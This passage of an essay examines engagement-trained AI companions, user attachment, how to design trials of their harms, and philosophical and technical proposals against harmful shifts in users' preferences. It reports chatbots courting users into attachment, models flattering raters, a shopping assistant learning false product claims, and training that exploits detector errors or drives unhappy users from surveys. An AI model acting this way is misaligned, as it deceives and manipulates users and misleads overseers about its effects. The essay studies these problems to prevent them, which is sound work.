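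The simulation shows that an agent will not avoid a harm that its reward leaves out. But the researchers programmed comfort to cause harm, so the simulation is not evidence that it does so in reality. If each evening of comfort added 0.1 points of lasting harm, fifty evenings would leave the user five points worse off. If comfort instead gave her the confidence to ring a friend, each evening might remove 0.1 points of harm, and the same engagement-seeking agent would leave her five points better off.

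Real users have shown something like the first part of the simulated pattern. Relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood after a conversation but did not improve their emotional or social health. But the trial did not find harm building up on average over four weeks. The assumption that most needs testing is that harm builds up over a year of heavy use.

### A million attached users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Applied to 700 million people, OpenAI's rate gives a rough figure of just over a million, since the user count covers several companies' systems and the rate is for ChatGPT alone.

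Because attachment is rare, the estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If only 0.05% of users were attached, and the detection method wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, the measured rate would still be 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people flagged would not be attached. A weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same million people show attachment every week or a different million do, and the yearly total would be much larger in the second case.

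Even a perfectly accurate count of attached people might include some who are flourishing, and it would not show why people are attached. People who are already isolated may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, as in the example of the lonely town. They would appear in OpenAI's figures whether ChatGPT had made their lives worse, made them better or had no effect.

The same goes for distress among users. In *Psychometric properties and age- and gender-specific normative values*, about 8% of 3,208 people aged 60 and over scored 6 or more on the PHQ-4. Chatbot users are a different population, but the same rate among 700 million users would be about 56 million people. A company could truthfully report that tens of millions of its users were in distress, and nobody could tell from that total whether its product had caused none of those cases or a few hundred thousand.

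### A trial that could answer the question

To isolate the effect of preference training, a developer would start several models from the same base and change only the reward. One version would learn from users' immediate ratings and another from whether users came back. A third, for comparison, would train for the same number of steps on scores from trained raters who applied a written standard and ignored how pleasant a reply was. Memory, voice, safety filters and design would be identical. Another group of participants would not be assigned a chatbot, because comparing the three versions only with one another would hide any harm they all caused.

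Participants in a trial should decide how much they talk to the chatbot. A model trained for engagement may harm people by keeping them up at night, and a trial that limited use to ten minutes a day could miss that harm. Researchers would still have to analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to, however much they used the chatbot, to avoid bringing back the self-selection that random assignment removes.

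The trial should last much longer than a month. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of a chatbot designed for mental health, gave participants questionnaires at the start, three times during the six weeks of use, and again at week 10, month 6 and month 12. A similar schedule would show whether any damage outlasted the use of the chatbot.

Recruiting people who already use companions heavily would make harm easier to detect and the trial easier to justify ethically, since they would be exposed anyway. But they may be attached to their current chatbot, and losing it could upset them. Every group assigned a chatbot should therefore get a new one, so that the distress of switching affects those groups equally. The group not assigned a chatbot would keep using their existing ones, which would make comparisons with that group harder to interpret.

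The number of people the trial needs depends heavily on the choice of outcome. In the earlier example, 2% of users worsen by a full standard deviation. If scores before and after again correlate at 0.8, researchers would need about 48,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm by comparing the shares past a cut-off at the end. They would need about 14,500 per group if they compared average scores and adjusted for where people started, and about 11,500 if they counted people whose scores had worsened by at least one standard deviation. Counting large falls would also keep small gains among other users from cancelling out the harm.

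Some people will get much worse in any group. In *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service*, a study of online treatment with no control group, 11 of the 289 people (3.8%) who completed the final depression questionnaire had deteriorated. If about 4% of the comparison group deteriorates, the trial would need roughly these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the extra cases.

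| Extra people who deteriorate | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 6,700 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 25,500 |
| 1.5 in 1,000 | 273,000 |

The bottom row is for a harm as rare as the attachment OpenAI reported. Academic researchers could not realistically recruit that many people, but a large company could. Irvine and colleagues' engagement tests on the Chai app used groups of 10,000 new daily users, enough to detect one extra case in a hundred if nearly all of them answered a wellbeing questionnaire. Many would not answer, and those who had become most unhappy might be the least likely to, so the company would have to follow up people who stopped responding, including those who had deleted the app.

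The researchers should also agree in advance when to stop, both for individuals and for the trial as a whole. For individuals, the mental-health pilot had a clinician review every session that its safety system flagged, to check that the chatbot had told the person how to get human help. *Confiding in AI* also tested an automated check against OpenAI's published rules for its models, using 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis. The check reliably caught bad responses to the crises themselves, but it was inconsistent about less acute distress and almost never flagged sycophancy, so a trial that monitored only flagged conversations could miss someone who was slowly getting worse. A large decline in wellbeing on a regular questionnaire should also prompt a call from a clinician. Neither the WHO-5 nor the PHQ-4 asks about suicidal thoughts, so the researchers would need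 to ask separately. They should count anyone they withdraw for safety as having deteriorated, because otherwise the most harmful chatbot could look safe when the people it harmed most were missing from the results.

For the trial as a whole, an independent board would compare the groups at planned intervals. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the board checked five times and stopped whenever a difference reached the usual 5% significance level, it would stop about 14% of trials in which the chatbots were equally safe. It would therefore need a stricter standard at the early checks, but it could reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit.

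The board would also need a rule for deciding that a model was safe enough, because a small trial can miss harm. Suppose it would accept at most one extra deterioration per hundred users. With 6,700 people in each group and the same deterioration rate in both, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7 fewer cases per hundred to 0.7 more, so the model would pass. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would reach 1.7 extra cases per hundred, so the board could not clear the model even though it had seen no difference between the groups.

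## Which changes in preference are bad, if preferences always change?

Suppose the man in the companion example has become attached to the chatbot. He looks forward to hearing that it missed him, and he says he is glad it won him over. A month earlier, he thought such talk was fake and would have refused it if asked. If his scores on a wellbeing questionnaire haven't changed, it is natural to go by his own opinion, but his earlier and current opinions conflict.

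His current opinion of the attachment is better informed, because he now knows what it is like and could only guess before. But the chatbot's courting produced that opinion, whereas he formed his earlier one before the chatbot had any influence on him.

### The poet and the fox

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

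Derek's earlier self wants the change and his later self rejects it, the reverse of the companion user's case. If we always trusted the later self, we would spare Derek a life he rates at −10 per step, but we would also approve of the courting. Always trusting the earlier self would block the courting but commit Derek to that life.

Satisfaction can be misleading even when nobody has regrets. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In a 1982 essay, available online as *Sour grapes* (2010), he asks why a just society should go by what people want if their circumstances have already shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is sure he will never have them, but a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. Philosophers call a preference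 like the fox's an adaptive preference.

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster gives two reasons why satisfying such preferences isn't enough. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so satisfaction could not help us choose between policies. Second, the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Both points apply to relational AI. If users came to love whichever companion they had used for a month, their ratings could not show which companion was best. A lonely man who has decided that friends are too much trouble may be content with a chatbot, but he might have been better off with friends.

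But adaptation isn't always a mistake. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess instead of football has adapted to what she can do, and few people would call her new passion second-rate. The companion user's case also differs from the fox's, because the fox adjusted to his situation by himself, while the chatbot's training rewarded it for changing the man.

### Eight answers to the question of whose view counts

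Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give a system when preferences change. In the companion example, the user rates plain replies 6 and courting replies 2 before he becomes attached. Afterwards, he rates plain replies 3 and courting replies 8. The table applies each objective to four turns, with plain replies as the inaction baseline.

| Objective | Whose view scores each turn | Always plain | Always courting |
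|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The view he holds at that turn | 24 | 26 |
| Final reward | The view he holds at the end | 24 | 32 |
| Initial reward | The view he held at the start | 24 | 8 |
| Natural-shift reward | The view he would have held at that turn under plain replies | 24 | 8 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The view he holds at that turn, but the system may not alter how his views develop | 24 | Not allowed |
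| Myopic reward | His current view, counting only the next reply | 6 | 2 |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designer selects | 24 (original) or 12 (attached) | 8 (original) or 32 (attached) |
| ParetoUD | Both views, and neither total may fall below its total under plain replies | 24 and 12 | 8 and 32, so not allowed |

Real-time and final reward both favour courting. Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it leaves out every objection the man had along the way, and it would favour courting even in a one-turn conversation, by 8 to 6. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A model can then earn a higher reward by flattering the rater or hiding information.

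Initial reward protects the man from courting, but it leads to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers learn a reward model from a user named Charlie while he endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging those habits even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because by then he may repeat the preferences that the chatbot has kept in place. Initial reward also doesn't rule out influence. An assistant that followed the young Derek's preferences would turn him into a poet and keep him one.

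Natural-shift reward avoids some of this lock-in by using the views a person would have come to hold anyway, but those views may be no wiser. Suppose a break-up would have left the man attached from the second turn onwards, even with plain replies. The best policy under this objective would then be one plain reply followed by three courting ones, for a total of 30. The objective also does not reward a therapy chatbot for helping someone want better things than they otherwise would.

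The constrained objective goes further and forbids any change in how the person's views develop. In the companion example, only plain replies meet this rule. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples, so a designer using this rule might be unable to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

Myopic reward can still favour courting if the user enjoys it from the start, and it misses benefits that take time to appear. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right view, but nobody has a neutral way to pick it. A well-known proposal is to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach this ideal state of mind and report what they want from there.

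ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if it scores at least as high as inaction by every view the person could come to hold, and if no other policy that meets this condition scores higher by one view without scoring lower by another. In the companion example, each courting reply loses four points by the original view and gains five by the attached view, so any policy that includes courting fails.

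The test is less strict when the chatbot has a better alternative to plain replies. Suppose it can also send an unusually helpful reply, which scores 8 under the original view and 4 under the attached view. Four of these would total 32 and 16, so the chatbot would no longer be confined to plain replies. But three helpful replies and one courting reply would total 26 and 20, which also beats plain replies under both views. ParetoUD doesn't rank either policy above the other, because each scores higher under a different view. A sufficiently useful chatbot could therefore court its users a little and still pass.

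All these results depend on which moment counts as the start. Suppose the man arrives already attached because another app courted him last year. His attachment is permanent, so it is his initial view, his final view and the view he would hold under plain replies. It is also the only view he can still come to hold, and ParetoUD uses only such views. Seven of the eight objectives now favour courting, and privileged reward does too unless the designer privileges a view the man no longer holds. This situation is plausible, since many people in the relationship-seeking trial had already used AI for companionship or emotional support.

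### Asking what people need

If neither the earlier nor the later preference has authority, a designer could judge the change by another standard. Kirk and colleagues use Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which holds that people do well when they have competence (the experience of mastering something), autonomy (making choices that are their own) and relatedness (a sense of belonging). They propose socioaffective alignment, which means aligning a system with a person's goals while allowing for how the system and the person influence each other. They connect each of the three needs with a dilemma.

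The dilemma for competence is between a user's present and future interests. An assistant that solves every problem immediately may please someone today but leave him less able to cope next year. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could deliberately add friction to discourage people from asking for help they don't need, and could use evidence and argument to support changes the user has asked for.

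Autonomy raises the question of how people can direct their own lives while a system is shaping what they want. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so an AI companion's suggestions may influence them more than the quality of those suggestions warrants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish legitimate change from undue influence. Everyone's tastes come partly from parents, friends and advertising, so outside influence alone can't make a preference inauthentic.

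For relatedness, the dilemma is between the comfort of an AI companion and the need for human connection. A companion can ease loneliness, and Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that the support users perceive may help prevent suicide. But someone used to a companion that never argues may lose the ability to compromise with people who do. The lower satisfaction with human company in the three-week sycophancy study could be an early sign of this, or only a contrast effect.

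The theory offers a way around Elster's problem because it gives researchers something to measure besides how much people like the chatbot. A man whose standards have fallen may report that he is satisfied with his chatbot but still score low on belonging. But needs can conflict, just as preferences can. An isolated man might gain some sense of belonging from a companion and lose some control over his evenings, and the theory doesn't specify how to weigh the gain against the loss. Kirk and colleagues present the dilemmas as open research questions.

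### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how they do so. They argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and that they form partly through people's interactions with their surroundings. In their proposal, a system should aim to improve a person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, over the whole interaction. It must also respect five constraints on how the person's preferences may change, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

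Carroll and colleagues list the lack of such meta-preferences as a limitation of their model. The companion user might say that he would rather not become attached, even though he knows he would enjoy it. His scores for individual replies don't reflect this preference. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for making him attached, but courting's lead in real-time reward keeps growing, so it would outweigh the penalty in a long enough conversation. A constraint against making him attached would hold regardless of the reward.

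*Inner coherence* limits how much conflict a system may create between a person's layers of preference. An AI companion would violate this limit if it indulged the man's wish for easy company every night while he also wanted to be a better friend to the people around him.

*Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied a person may be when looking back from the end of the interaction. Kanwal and Tran intend it to catch choices that please people now but that they regret later. But the attached man looks back on four turns of courting with complete approval, so courting passes. Like final reward, this constraint misses influence that changes the person doing the judging, so the other constraints have to address it.

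*Bounded influence* sets a budget $B$ for the difference the system makes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy, and $d$ measures the distance between the preferences expected under each policy. Kanwal and Tran cap this distance at every step. As written, the cap limits how far the person's expected preferences can ever be from the baseline, however slowly they change, though Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

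Because the budget adds up the distance at every step, it penalizes lasting changes most. Suppose a chatbot makes a shy man one unit more willing to call his friends. If each step is a day, he uses one unit of the budget every day he stays that way, so he would exceed a budget of 30 in about a month. Another user who became obsessed with the chatbot, a change of three units, but recovered after a week would use only 21. A designer could avoid this by counting each change only once or by choosing a better baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system could use a human tutor as its baseline instead of no intervention.

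*Epistemic integrity* requires that a system not make people more mistaken about facts that affect their preferences. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about education sometimes rested on inaccurate folk theories and changed when someone corrected those theories. This constraint gives the clearest objection to courting. A chatbot that writes "I missed you" invites the man to believe something that is probably false, and his attachment may depend on that belief. In the relationship-seeking trial, the warmer chatbots slightly raised people's belief that AI is conscious, which gives some reason for concern. But experts disagree about machine consciousness, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited.

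*Empowerment under uncertainty* favors keeping the person's options open when a system isn't sure what he wants. This also counts against courting in the example, because the attachment is permanent. The user would lose much less if he could leave it behind after a few weeks.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for tending to recommend doing nothing. Their own constraints are more flexible because a designer can set the tolerances, but that flexibility is also the proposal's main weakness. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much conflict or regret to allow, and what baseline to use. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline fails when someone's existing preferences are already harming him, as in addiction. A strict influence budget would then stop the system from helping him change those preferences.

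### When is it paternalism to override what people want?

Many people like warm chatbots, and a majority of participants chose the affirming one in the last of the five sycophancy studies. A developer who removes the warmth for users' own good treats adults as poor judges of their own lives. People may reasonably want comfort more than criticism after a bad day, and nobody thinks less of them for getting it from a dog or a novel.

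The objection is most convincing for a user who has full information. For example, an 80-year-old widow might know that her companion is a program, that it has no feelings as far as anyone can tell, and that the company profits from her subscription. She has read about the risks and still wants it to ask after her garden as though it cared. Courting her this way doesn't deceive her, so epistemic integrity is no reason to stop it.

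Elster's argument still casts doubt on the widow's preference, since she may prefer the chatbot only because no friends live nearby. But taking the chatbot away would not give her friends. Just as the remedy for the fox was to give him the grapes, the remedy for the widow is to give her a way to meet people, such as a lift to the community centre. If she still prefers the chatbot after that, the case for interfering becomes very weak.

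Full information has less effect when it arrives late. Many smokers continue even though they know what smoking does to them. If the widow learned how the companion worked only after a year of daily use, her consent would be harder to interpret than if she had known on the first day. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already consider it legitimate to use medical and public health measures to change some preferences, such as those that addiction produces. They add that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from ones formed under coercion or illness. Few companion users are likely to fall into these categories, so the precedent supports intervention for a minority more than a general rule against warmth.

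Withdrawal distress is a harder case because it can be used to argue for or against AI companions. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of heartbreak when companies changed their rules on sexual content, distress when companions went offline for maintenance, and grief when services closed. A defender of companions can say this suffering shows how much people valued them. Kirk and colleagues see a danger, because a system that arouses strong emotions can become hard to switch off even if it never asks to stay on.

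But distress at losing a companion doesn't show that the attachment was good, since people miss bad habits as well as good friends. It does give a developer a reason not to withdraw a companion abruptly, however the attachment began. Switching the attached man to plain replies would leave him five points a turn worse off, judged by the only preferences he now has. The developer could learn his view of the companion more fairly by asking him some weeks after the last conversation, when the distress has faded. If he still wants it back then, the pain of stopping is a less likely explanation.

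Later regret seems to support the paternalist. A user might leave his AI companion after two years, find that he has lost touch with his friends and wish that somebody had stopped him. His testimony deserves weight because he has lived both with the attachment and without it. A lack of regret is much weaker evidence against intervening, since a system that keeps people attached also keeps them from regretting it. But regret can also mislead, because he may be ashamed of what other people say about companions, and he doesn't know how lonely he would have been during those two years without one.

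Even well-founded regret doesn't show that somebody should have overruled him. He might have wanted only a warning, or a way to set his own limits in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that refuses is enforcing her own rule rather than a developer's. It still has to stop refusing at some point, because Alice may have changed her mind for good reasons.

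The charge of paternalism also depends on what users asked for. The companion user didn't want to be courted when the conversation began, so courting him overrides wishes that plain replies would respect. A developer who doesn't court people by default hardly restricts anyone if users can ask for more warmth. The charge is stronger when a developer refuses a clear request from someone who understands what she is asking for.

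Some objections to affirmation are about protecting other people, not protecting users from themselves. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received affirming replies were less willing to apologise or make amends. If the evening user's chatbot persuades her that she owes her sister nothing, her sister is also harmed, and she never agreed to that.

### The danger of holding people to what they used to want

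A designer who worries about influence may be tempted to fix a user's preferences as they were on the first day. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to explore what could go wrong. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, represent a person's values as a point $V$, the assistant's picture of those values as $M$, and the values that would serve the person best in current conditions as $E$. In the version for one user, the points move according to

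$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

The person learns from experience at rate $w$, which moves $V$ towards $E$. The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$, and its influence $\alpha$ pulls the person back towards that picture, which is always somewhat out of date. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the person ends up trailing behind them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

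With the paper's default settings ($w = 0.05$ and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$), the person lags by 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. An assistant that updated its picture of the person four times as fast would reduce the lag to 25.

The user might not notice that the assistant is holding her back, because the gap between her values and the assistant's picture of them settles at $v/\lambda$ however much the assistant influences her. At the default settings, that gap is ten steps' worth of change, so the assistant seems equally faithful whether or not it is slowing her down. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because people in the model keep using an assistant that matches their values even when both no longer fit the world. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the remaining gap.

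For the evening user, the trap might begin in March, when she tells her chatbot that her sister is selfish. By June she has started to see her sister's side, but the chatbot draws on the earlier conversations and still offers her sympathy for having a selfish sister. No one intended to change her mind, but the chatbot keeps reinforcing an opinion that she would otherwise have outgrown.

Tomašev and colleagues use algebra and simulated people, so their results don't show how strongly real assistants hold anyone back. They also assume that some set of values is best for current conditions and that moving towards it is an improvement. They acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty, in which case the lag could be good. They suggest an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values no longer suit her environment. The assistant would need to know which values do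 suit it, so somebody would again have to choose a privileged view.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on two philosophers to argue against freezing preferences. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform people in ways they could not have foreseen, and an assistant that holds someone to her present values might keep her from having such experiences. Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should base her choices on a weighted combination of what her past, present and future selves value.

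We can try Pettigrew's idea on the companion user. If both of his possible selves count whatever the chatbot does, plain replies score higher as long as the unattached self has more than five-ninths of the weight. But the attached self will exist only if the chatbot courts him. If a self counts only if it comes to exist, plain replies score 24, judged by the unattached self alone, and courting scores higher only if the attached self has more than two-thirds of the weight. The answer therefore depends both on the weights and on whether a person the chatbot has yet to create should count in the decision to create him.

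## What could be optimised instead, and does it work?

To avoid harmful changes in users' preferences, a developer can alter the reward, wait longer before judging a reply, constrain training, or redesign the rest of the product. Most of these proposals have been studied only mathematically or with simulated users. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested training on hindsight with 200 people, but for shopping advice rather than companionship.

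### Taking agreement out of the reward

Shapira and colleagues showed that training makes agreement more common when agreeing replies carry more reward weight. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to cancel this effect:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the reply agrees with the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty applies only when the user is mistaken, and its size is

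$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting ones.

In the example where the evening user wrongly concludes that her sister wants to cut her off, agreeing replies score 1.5 and correcting ones 1.0. The formula gives agreeing replies a penalty of 0.5, which makes the scores equal. Agreement then stays at the base model's 20% even at $\beta = 10$, where it would reach 97% without the penalty.

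The right penalty can also depend on how hard the developer trains. In the other example given earlier, all agreeing replies score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the rest score 4. The right penalty is about 0.45 at $\beta = 0.5$, but zero under the harder training of $\beta = 1$, because the few excellent corrections then outweigh the agreeing replies.

The formula guarantees that the trained model agrees with the user's error no more often than the base model did. Of all the models that meet this condition, it gives the one closest in KL divergence to what training would otherwise have produced, so it changes the other effects of training as little as possible.

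The penalty doesn't reduce agreement below the base model's level, though. If the base model agreed with 20% of mistakes, the corrected model may too. The penalty is also the same for every agreeing reply, so training can still replace lukewarm agreement with the gushing kind that raters love. It doesn't affect courting, because a reply like "I missed you" neither agrees nor disagrees with anything. The same mathematics would work with a detector of courting, but would only keep courting at the base model's level.

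Calculating a separate penalty for every conversation would take too much compute at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all of them. It controls only the average rate of agreement across conversations. Suppose the reward gap is 0.2 in half of conversations and 0.8 in the other half, with base agreement at 20% and $\beta = 1$. A penalty of about 0.53 keeps average agreement at 20%, but agreement falls to 15% where the gap is small and rises to 25% where it is large.

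A bigger obstacle for relational AI is that the penalty requires reliably detecting when the chatbot agrees with a false belief. If a user says their sister wants to cut them off, they may be right, and the chatbot has heard only one side. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity as the detector, but they warn that any detector will make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit during training. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out a booking assistant's lies, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

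Shapira and colleagues describe their remedy as theoretical. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among candidate replies. This finding supports the idea in tests on models, but doesn't show how people would respond to the resulting replies.

### Penalising changes in what users want

In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues penalised changes in the user directly. They added two terms to the usual engagement objective:

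$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

The three terms score the same choices by the preferences the user has at the time ($u_t$), the preferences they began with ($u_0$), and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$). The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

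In the companion example, with plain replies as the baseline, four plain replies score 24 on every term. Four courting replies score 26 by the man's current preferences but 8 on each of the other two terms. With equal weights, plain replies total 72 and courting replies 42. Plain replies score higher at every length of conversation if the weights on the other two terms add up to at least a half. With smaller weights, courting replies still score higher once the conversation is long enough, so a small penalty would only delay the courting.

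The last term is the hardest to calculate, because nobody can observe how a user would have changed under a different system. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict this from 10,000 simulated histories, each recording what a user had seen and chosen over ten steps. The model could then simulate users' reactions to an unreleased recommender.

A penalised recommender trained using only this learned model did well when tested on the simulated users themselves. It scored 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by users' initial preferences, compared with 6.40 and −1.24 for an unpenalised recommender trained the same way.

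The learned model was less reliable for judging how bad a harmful system was. It estimated that the unpenalised long-term recommender, trained directly on the simulated users, would score 1.28 by the users' initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, so a developer relying on it would have picked the better system without learning that the other scored below zero.

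Chatbots would need a different baseline, because random replies would be nonsense, while random recommendations are still real articles. A developer could instead withhold relationship-seeking behaviour from a random group of users and learn from them how preferences change without it. Carroll and colleagues expect the method to need much more data for real people, because their preferences depend on beliefs about the world. The method also penalises any change, even a good one, that is not on the list of shifts designers consider safe.

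### Judging replies by what happens later

Neither penalty changes when the reward is given. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Telling her that he is probably just busy is reasonable on any one evening, but repeating it for weeks can stop her from facing the situation. Rating each reply on its own would never penalise this repetition.

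Rewarding the later outcome instead is difficult because a late result is hard to trace to one reply, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Suppose one affirming reply lowers a user's wellbeing a month later by 0.02 standard deviations (SD). A developer would need about 39,000 users randomly chosen to receive the reply, and as many who didn't receive it, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. If the same reply raised immediate ratings by 0.5 SD, about 63 users in each group would be enough to detect the increase with the same probability.

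Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways around this problem. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check whether those features predict better lives for users.

A developer could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and credit each reply with the change in the prediction. If predicted clarity about the relationship rises from 40 to 46 after one reply and falls to 43 after the next, the replies get credits of +6 and −3. These credits speed up learning without changing which policy is best, provided they are added to the final outcome in the right way. The developer still has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and if the predictions replace the real outcome, the policy can learn to exploit their errors.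 The most resource-intensive option is to wait for the outcomes and train on comparisons between whole conversations, preferring those that left people with less regret.

Liang and colleagues avoid waiting for the outcome by simulating it. Their chatbot advises a shopper on three products, using facts the shopper can't see. When they trained it on ratings that simulated shoppers gave straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the value of the purchases fell. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had the 8K resolution the shopper needed.

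In the hindsight version, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees this before judging. A false promise then no longer earns a better rating, because nothing the chatbot says can change the television's resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even when the simulation contains errors, since the errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. That removes the incentive to mislead, but training could still favour advice that scores well only because of the simulator's mistakes.

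They then gave people imaginary shopping tasks with set requirements, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

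The team measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item. People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would not have seen the problem. The benefit may not extend far beyond advice of this kind. On a public test of sycophancy, where lower is better, hindsight training improved the original model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667.

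The study didn't measure wellbeing, and a television's resolution is much easier to check than the effect of advice about the user's sister. Training a companion this way would require a simulator to predict how the sister would react to a cold message, based only on the user's complaints about her.

Hindsight also corrects mistaken expectations but not altered preferences. Liang and colleagues' theory assumes that the user's values stay the same throughout, so their method would still reward courting that the attached man has come to approve of.

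### What happens when wellbeing becomes the target?

A developer could wait some weeks, ask real users how they are doing, and train on their answers. But a questionnaire that is a good measure can still be a poor training target, because a chatbot might raise scores by cheering people up just before the survey or by persuading them that they are doing better than they are.

Optimising for average wellbeing might also raise the average by driving away the unhappiest users. Suppose 20% of users score 40 on the WHO-5 wellbeing scale and the rest score 70, for an average of 64. If half of the unhappy group stop answering, the average among those who remain rises to about 67, though nobody feels any better. This could happen without anyone planning it, because training or model selection would favour replies that happened to drive those people away.

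A developer could reduce the problem by sending surveys at unpredictable times, following up with people who leave, and keeping some measures out of training. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. They suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Starting with evaluation is sensible because the chatbot can't learn to exploit a score that doesn't influence its training.

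Follow-ups also require sensitive data. A record that links someone's wellbeing score to months of private conversation would be valuable to advertisers and dangerous if it leaked. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already optimise for engagement without checking how it affects people. That is a good reason to measure the effects, but it doesn't justify measuring everyone, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could evaluate a model on a small group of volunteers.

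### A floor on wellbeing

Instead of maximising wellbeing, a developer could maximise what users like while refusing to let wellbeing fall too far:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[W] \ge w_0$$

$R$ is the total reward from users' preferences, $W$ is a user's wellbeing after, say, six months, and $w_0$ is the floor for $W$. The developer might set the floor at the average wellbeing of similar people who don't use the chatbot. As long as $W$ stays above it, nobody has to decide how much enjoyment is worth a point of wellbeing.

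The weakness is that a few users can get much worse while gains for others keep the average above the floor. Training could even favour this outcome. If dependence in a few users brings in a lot of reward, the model can earn that reward and stay above the floor by making small improvements for everyone else.

A stricter constraint counts the people who get much worse:

$$P_{\pi}(\Delta W \le -10) \ \le\ P_{0}(\Delta W \le -10) + \varepsilon$$

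The left side is the share of users whose WHO-5 score falls by at least 10 points, $P_0$ is the same share in a comparison group, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra share the developer will accept. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred, a model that harmed five extra people in a hundred would fail.

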